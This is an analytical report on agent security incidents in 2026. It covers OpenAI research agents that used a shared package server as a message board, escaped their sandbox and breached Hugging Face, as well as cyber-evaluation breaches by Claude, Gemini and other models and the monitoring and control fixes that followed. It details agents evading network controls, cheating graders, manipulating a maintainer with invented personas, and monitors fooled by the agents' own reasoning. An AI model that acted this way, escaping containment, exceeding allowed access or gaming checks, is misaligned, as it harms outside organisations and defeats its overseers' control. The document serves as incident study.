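One argument for a ban is that OpenClaw is hard to secure. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security company Sophos considers it safe only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data, and expects even experienced organisations to struggle with the configuration. Sophos sells security products, but OpenClaw's own security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, is cautious too. He told Infosecurity Magazine that there was no "perfectly secure set-up" and that he would not give such an agent unrestricted access to his business. Researchers filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, more than six a day, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). A company that approves the software has to keep up with these advisories. Another argument is that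 a ban is quick to announce and easy to understand.

The argument against a ban is that employees will use personal agents anyway. For this reason, TechTarget recommends isolated machines, approved skills and continuous monitoring instead of an outright ban. An approved version lets the security team see what the agent does, cancel its credentials and install updates. Employees who break a ban have a reason to hide the agent and may be slow to report an accident.

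Whether to ban OpenClaw or offer an approved, isolated version depends largely on how many people would ignore the ban and how much safer the approved version is. In a company where 100 people want OpenClaw, 30 might install it with full access despite a ban. If the company offered an isolated version instead, 80 might use it and 10 might still install their own. Total risk would then be lower only if an isolated installation were less than a quarter as risky as an uncontrolled one, because 10 + 80 × 0.25 = 30. If only 12 people would break the ban, an isolated installation would have to be less than one-fortieth as risky. These figures are made up and leave out the value of the agents' work, but they illustrate how approval adds risk by bringing in people who would have obeyed the ban, which its supporters tend to overlook.

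No study appears to have compared companies that banned OpenClaw with companies that offered an isolated version instead. Until one does, a ban seems the better choice for a company that already allows only a short list of programs on its computers, since few employees could get around it. A company whose staff install their own tools has more reason to offer an isolated version, provided it can do enough of the work people want. If it can't read real email, for instance, people who wanted an email assistant will probably go back to using their own copy of OpenClaw.

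Both policies work better if the company also controls access to its accounts. Microsoft recommends requiring an administrator's consent before an outside application gets powerful permissions. This can stop a personal agent from connecting to a work mailbox, even if the agent runs on a home computer and the security team hasn't found it. But it does not stop an agent that uses a browser where the employee is already logged in. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of a news article, lists saved browser passwords and personal access tokens among the other ways employees' agents get into company systems. To block these methods, the company would have to restrict which devices can log in at all, which would also affect employees who have never used an agent.

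## OpenAI's research environment, May to September 2026

A company that bans OpenClaw first has to find out who is running it. OpenAI did not have this problem in its research clusters, the groups of computers on which it trains and tests models. Its own staff launched the runs there, and it controlled the machines, accounts and network. Even so, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in these clusters got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

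Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. On 26 August the company published a long technical report and a post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the report and adds some details. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, examine internal records and publish their own report on the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

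### A container for each run, and one server for many

OpenAI ran training and testing tasks in a service that created a separate container for each run. Inside the container, the agent had a command line, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, with rules that varied by task. It intended some runs to have no internet access or tools. Others could install packages or fetch web content through a central cache.

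An agent that writes and tests code often needs packages that its container lacks. OpenAI did not want containers to contact public registries directly, so it hosted a package server, JFrog's Artifactory, which downloaded packages from the internet and passed them on to the containers. According to OpenAI, this reduced direct outside access and made the environment more reliable. The setup resembles the narrow access that the web shop's agent needed, with a single package registry on the allowlist.

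But the server had its own internet connection, so an agent that could control the server's requests could reach the internet through it. OpenAI had used containers to separate the runs from each other, but many runs logged in to the server with the same credential, which let an agent leave files there for agents in other runs to read. Installing software only requires read access, so a credential that followed least privilege would not have allowed this.

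### From an impossible task to a message board

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible by blocking the agent's internet access. The agent kept trying, and its failed attempt to reach the internet through the package server left a file there as a side effect. Four days later another agent, which was missing a file it needed, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file if they had it.

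Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. The shared credential let them do this without a software flaw. By 26 May, some agents had also found a flaw in the server and used it to reach the internet, partly using information from the board.

These were reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An agent that solved a task by getting around a restriction could still receive the reward. A leaky sandbox in training can therefore teach the model to look for leaks, as well as exposing the systems around it. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that led the July break-in.

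The break-in came from an evaluation environment, the computers and tasks a company uses to test a model, often with its normal safeguards switched off. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, and a research model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI did not plan to release.

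The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198, some of which may be impossible, made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longest were more likely to join the board. The unsolved tasks gave the agents a reason to search for a way out, a security risk that people who choose test questions would not normally consider.

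Internet access helped the agents cheat because they could work out the answers from ExploitGym's public code, but the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. OpenAI reports that most agents already had the answer to their task, but that some had read a public paper about ExploitGym and warned the others that the grader might also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

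### Who knew, and who could stop the tests

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What they did about the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | On-call responders | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
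| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the package server fail | Security responders and their leaders, who did not know the significance of the message board | Took the server offline, repaired it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | Apparently nobody | Runs continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody | Runs continued |
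| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to the tests and then to Hugging Face | Responders, then executives | Began stopping runs on 19 July and had blocked all new ones by 20 July |

A team first saw the agents' activity in late May, about 55 days before the full stop. OpenAI has not named the team. It is also unclear whether the team could have stopped a run itself or whom it told, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how the agents were communicating.

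The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was probably the best chance to prevent it. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and understood that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. They still advised that the run could continue. OpenAI does not say why. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the responders may have taken an alarm about hacking as a sign that the test was working.

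Stopping that one run might not have been enough, because agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before the alert, and runs in other experiments depended on the same server. Removing the danger would have required taking the server offline or stopping everything that could reach it, which would have interrupted many researchers' work. The on-call staff advised on a single run, and OpenAI's account does not make clear who could have ordered a wider shutdown.

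On 5 July the responders took the server offline, after it had already failed. They found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. Over two days they removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests that agents could make. They seem to have treated the problem mainly as a compromised server, since the tests that had compromised it resumed on 7 July. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it again about 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

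Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The company had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible.

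After OpenAI decided to stop the research model, it took days to find every copy. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything that used this family of models. They then found another saved version, which they shut down on 29 July. The company is now building a tool that can halt all evaluations of a given type at once, so it presumably had no quick way to do this in July.

### Did the agents need a package server?

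Critics asked why OpenAI didn't simply disconnect its models from the internet, which would have made a package server with an outside connection unnecessary. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes two people who think this is harder than the critics suggest. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that such comments showed a growing gap between what the public expects and how companies train and test advanced models, but also considered sandboxing a tractable problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that physically separating the data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost.

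Adler's objection applies to physical separation, but isolating the agents did not require it. OpenAI could have left its researchers connected and cut only the routes from the containers to the outside. The agents would still have needed software, but OpenAI could have installed common packages in each container before the run, or filled a package server in advance and then disconnected it from the internet.

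Both alternatives have drawbacks. The packages an agent will need are as hard to list beforehand as its other needs, and tasks would fail when one was missing. Agents might then respond as they did in May, when tasks failed for lack of a file. Somebody would also have to refresh the disconnected server regularly. With a live connection, OpenAI avoided this work for a large and changing collection of tasks.

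OpenAI's later decisions support the critics' main point. It removed the package server from the research service within weeks of the break-in, and by October it had concluded that training and most evaluation do not require the live internet. The server's connection was convenient but not essential, although OpenAI had to pause a lot of research to give it up. OpenAI had good reasons to have a package server, but they did not require one that many runs could write to and that could also contact the outside world.

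### The repairs after July

On 20 July OpenAI made microVMs mandatory for every run in the research service and at first denied all outbound access. It blocked the runs from the package server and then removed the server from the service. It also stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, according to a post it published on 18 August. It later allowed such work to resume case by case.

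These measures held up research for weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in mid-August many runs for Astra, OpenAI's next model, were still waiting for a secure environment, and that safety work had priority in the queue. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in specifically. Another reason was preliminary evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

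OpenAI's monitoring software now checks the model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and its actions for signs that an agent is cheating or getting around restrictions. The company also changed what happens after an alarm. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

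The 30-minute rule reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when a run continued unless someone decided to stop it. The responders had no clear standard for that decision. Under the new rule, a serious alert leads to a pause unless someone can show that it is false. The responders in June had established that the alert was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run, provided that OpenAI classed the alert as serious.

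A response under the rule can still take up to an hour, and the agents can act faster than that. On 11 July they extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC and posted live credentials on their message board 26 minutes later. An hour-long response can prevent such a theft only if the alarm comes at an earlier step, such as when an agent first reaches the internet. OpenAI is working on ways to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

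The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Experts told Fortune in early August that the investigation's computing costs alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff receive or what share are false. If most are false, staff may start to clear them without much thought, as developers do with permission prompts. Each unnecessary pause also delays a research team.

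### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One called its discovery of working credentials a major breakthrough, and another noted that an attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised.

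Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors of this kind on many of its advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. By May the company had given employees' coding agents a managed sandbox, an automatic reviewer and detailed logs. The research agents, which were better at hacking and had fewer safeguards, got less supervision. The classifiers would have spoiled the test, but OpenAI could have used a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person, since that does not change the score.

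OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident closely, which is one reason for caution. For its review of old runs, the company adjusted its methods to detect more of the behaviour it already knew about. If the current monitors include the same adjustments, they would do well on the July records but might do worse on an escape that looked different.

OpenAI also had an alarm two weeks before the breach, and a team had seen the disallowed internet access a month before the alarm. Paging someone earlier would have prevented the breach only if that person had stopped the tests. The 30-minute rule and the defined authority to stop runs are therefore at least as important as the monitors.

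METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents. They examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, so their results do not directly test the version behind OpenAI's claim. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The researchers also found a weakness that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its recent actions, and two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents.

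OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who could use only company devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The visit gave outsiders an unusually close look, but readers of the summary can't judge how serious the gaps were.

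A dispute over firings has made outside access more sensitive. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI denies the allegations, saying that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. Nothing published so far settles who is right. The three also warned that their former colleagues felt less free to speak. If so, the new procedures could be weaker, because a warning like the one in May helps only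 if staff who see a problem are willing to report it.

### The escape of 20 September

The new controls were tested in practice less than a month after OpenAI published its technical report. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify details about the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It could search a stored copy of the web but was supposed to have no connection to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* relies on OpenAI's account of what happened next.

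The search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent looked for the answer elsewhere. It guessed which public benchmark the question came from and searched a stored copy of that benchmark for the solution. When that failed, it tested its network access. The web proxy blocked a direct connection to a public chatbot, but the system that looks up internet addresses had a gap in its filtering, and the agent used this to pass questions to the chatbot. After a successful test, it sent 18 more questions. It included clues from the task in 14 of them and used the other four to ask about ways to get wider access to the web.

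A person acknowledged an alert, and the run should then have stopped automatically. It did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts. The people involved may have taken the failure of the automatic stop as a sign that the alert was not serious enough for one. If so, adding an automatic control made the responders less certain of their own responsibility.

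The response was still much better than in July. OpenAI's staff stopped the run within hours of the alert, compared with 55 days from the first sighting in May, and the company has reported no break-in at another organisation resulting from this escape. But the safety case for the run, the written argument that it was safe to proceed, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

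OpenAI abandoned that model's training, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. It also decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the environment further. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the escape.

### Training without the live internet

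The pause ended on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it lasted 11 days, which implies that the company counts from the day of the escape. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research environment. It described the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

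The attacking agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in services OpenAI ran itself. They escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a way to exchange messages through the timing of a shared processor's memory. The mandatory microVMs were better than containers, but they did not reliably hold agents with this much skill and computing power. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that the agents could use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes or routes the monitors would detect, and it depends on the monitors working.

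Shared services were again a major weakness. After July, OpenAI had closed many of its research environment's connections but kept some for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that each flaw gave them some limited internet access. Removing the package server had closed one such path, but the remaining services were harder to give up because staff need logs and identity checks to keep the environment secure.

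One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An organisation that installed every update promptly would still have had the flaw.

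OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Agents practise browsing and using applications in what the company calls an offline world, a large stored collection of web pages. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reprints a statement in which OpenAI says it has reserved substantial computing power to attack its own environment continuously. The results of these attacks now form part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

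OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. The number covers all the unauthorised actions found in the review, not only the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has not published a breakdown by severity. Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own.

OpenAI's newest statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes three barriers around research runs: a sandbox that limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine around that, and a network boundary that cuts off the whole cluster. It concludes from the July incident that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models, and states that monitoring now covers all internal use of such models with tools. If that is accurate, OpenAI has closed the gap that METR and Redwood measured in July, but no outside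 group has published a check of this claim. OpenAI plans to keep the live internet out of its advanced training until better safeguards justify wider access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be.

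## Anthropic's internal security work and the tests run by an outside contractor

OpenAI cut its agents off from the live internet only after they had escaped. Anthropic began blocking outbound traffic from its own computing clusters in April 2026, about three months before the Hugging Face breach. Claude models running in test environments built by a contractor still broke into outside organisations.

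### The hardening effort of April 2026

Early that month, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, gives the reasons. Well-resourced attackers had a motive to target Claude Mythos, a family of models that can find and exploit software flaws. Employees were running autonomous agents at a scale that existing access rules and monitoring could not handle. The company was also adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could cover it.

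Anthropic set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company also retired old configurations and some shared internal services. OpenAI's agents later reached the internet through this kind of shared service.

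Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had returned by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two and a half months on this work, it took about 31 engineer-years, not counting the researchers' time or the delay to new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the reassignment as a current response to the July incidents, but by Anthropic's account it came before them.

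When access is blocked by default, every job that downloads data or software needs an exception, which someone has to request, justify and keep up to date. Anthropic has not published how many exceptions it granted or how many accounts it removed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the new arrangement is.

### Agents used by Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the agents that its employees use. According to the company's summary, the most autonomous uses run either in a sandbox or with the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode. Software reviews changes to infrastructure code before anyone merges them. Anthropic also monitors agents offline, by having a model later read the records of what they did.

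Some of Anthropic's most autonomous agents may therefore run without a sandbox and depend on a classifier that can misjudge a command. After the July incidents, the company extended offline monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests this was possible before.

### A month without changes to training tasks

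In April Anthropic also had to stop changing the environments in which its models train. Each environment contains a task, the tools to attempt it and a way of scoring the result. Staff were creating environments faster than the company could check them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults began to appear faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic discovered that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

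A backlog like this grows even if the reviewers work at full speed. Suppose staff build 100 environments a week and reviewers can review 80. After ten weeks, 200 environments are waiting, and the company has to delay training or use unreviewed tasks.

Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the owners of the environments tested and repaired their own tasks. The company flagged over 10% of the environments it was using, for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and scoring that a model could cheat. Each flagged environment needed repair and a new certificate before it could enter another training run. The new process still depends on people, and in some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

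Faulty tasks, like the leaky sandboxes in OpenAI's training runs, can teach a model to get around obstacles. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. In a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face breach, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's other models never did.

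### Models that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic concedes that its hardening work missed evaluations, especially those in environments built by other companies. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but usually only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, builds such environments for several AI companies. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve secret information, the flag. Like OpenAI in its own hacking tests, Anthropic switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Its prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

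Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company has explained what it believed the other had done about the connection.

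- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to open the company's database.
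- An unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it worked out that the target had no connection with the exercise.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations from 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

The search had also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), posted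 on 9 September, the wider search found no further cases as serious as these four.

Each of the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to stop it.

### One run in 23,500

The July review covered 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, reached outside systems. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such run would be about 4% in a batch of 1,000, 50% in about 16,300 and nearly 99% in 100,000. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so an AI company that tests every new model will eventually see even a very rare failure.

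A low rate also makes the failure hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who picked 1% of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%. Anthropic has not published the size of its samples.

The risk in a misconfigured environment was probably higher than one in 23,500. The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic has not said how many had the open connection. If 1,000 did, their rate would be one in 167. The six runs were also not independent, since four used the same exercise. The seventh run can't simply be added to the six, because it was not among the 141,006. The counts are all Anthropic's own.

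### Four AI companies and one contractor

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured testing environment. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that Meta gave a similar explanation for a breach by its Muse Spark model.

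Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the others. Irregular says it told the affected AI companies in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop in all three cases, but only after it had entered the company's system, so the checks did not prevent the breaches.

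In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular focuses on the exercise in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular had checked the name but missed the domain, which was little known. The exercise gave models the fictional company's internal addresses, and the vast majority of runs stayed within them. However, models from several companies attacked the real domain, which lacked common security measures. Some of the breaches the AI companies disclosed may therefore have had the same victim, and nobody has published a total.

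Irregular says AI companies usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. Checking 5,000 runs at ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 14 people working around the clock for 60 hours. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour is of limited help, because the models are supposed to be hacking and most such tools flag the permitted attacks too. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

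Bad runs are hard to find by reading transcripts, but a record of outgoing connections would have been easier to check. If an environment is meant to have no internet access, any connection from it to a public address is a fault, whatever the model intended. Because Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, it would first have needed a reliable list of which environments were supposed to be sealed. Its plan to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers suggests that no such shared list existed.

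The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several outside critics of the postmortem. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the company gave three different causes for the name collision: human oversight, an obscure domain, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain later. Its promise to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last. Woodward also noted that the repairs had no deadlines or named owners, and concluded that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought a testing company should have solved the monitoring problem before selling its services.

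The most definite change reported at Irregular is that it cut off internet access for all the models it tests and would not restore it until it had a new process for containing them, according to an anonymous source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's co-founder, Omer Nevo, admitted in an interview with Calcalist that "we still have a lot to improve."

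### When internet access was intentional

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in July, but it had given its agents internet access deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that this let the agents download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI also switched off the developers' safeguards. The agents had to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

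In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided.

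| | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the prompts left out | Any limit on where to look for the flag | Any ban on particular uses of the internet |
| Runs with unauthorised actions | 6 of 141,006 reviewed, plus one found later | 10 of 122 |
| How the problem came to light | A search of old transcripts | An alert about outgoing traffic |
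| From the earliest known action to its discovery | About seven months | Three days |

AISI's rate of about one in 12 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because every AISI run had internet access and AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones.

AISI found the problem much faster because its security team watched the traffic leaving its research systems. On 28 July the team noticed data going out through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The monitoring was not designed for evaluations and could not block anything, but it was enough to start a response. The virtual machines also worked as intended, since no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems.

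AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough, although it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI said in August that staff would have to justify internet access each time. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI later decided to run future evaluations offline. Offline tests are less realistic, so they may underestimate what an attacker with internet access could do with the same model.

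### Configuration or alignment?

In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. There is a good case for this, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something, told them that everything was simulated and left the real internet open. The models used that connection, and according to EDRM, Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to escape. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes a similar view. Google also denied that Gemini's behaviour was misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline.

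By 31 August, Anthropic had concluded that operational security and alignment had both failed. It had first relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the internet a simulation. On 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on that reasoning.

Several experiments led to this change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the PyPI incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the incident from a point just before the model committed to uploading the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target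 might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs.

A single line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. But Kumari reports, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, that in AISI's later testing the model kept attacking the open-source project even after AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed that attack from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started it 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

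This comparison between models is the best evidence that configuration alone doesn't explain the behaviour, because the models acted differently in the same situation. Anthropic found a smaller difference when it rebuilt a misconfigured exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The simulation is limited as evidence because a model that says it is in a simulation is correct.

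With a rate of 30%, Anthropic also can't rely on better models alone, because the newer models would probably have caused incidents too over thousands of runs with an open connection. Isolation would have prevented the known breaches however the models behaved, and a company can check it before a test begins, so configuration is the more useful explanation for someone about to run tests. But that explanation is incomplete, because any configuration will sometimes be wrong, and the damage then depends on what the model does.

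The two failures are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests, because a model's reasoning can weaken the monitoring around it. When Anthropic ran part of its offline monitor on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only around 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitoring model accepted this. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Auto mode's classifier, which partly serves as a sandbox for Anthropic's staff, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

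### The new rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations in August. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It says it also follows these practices internally.

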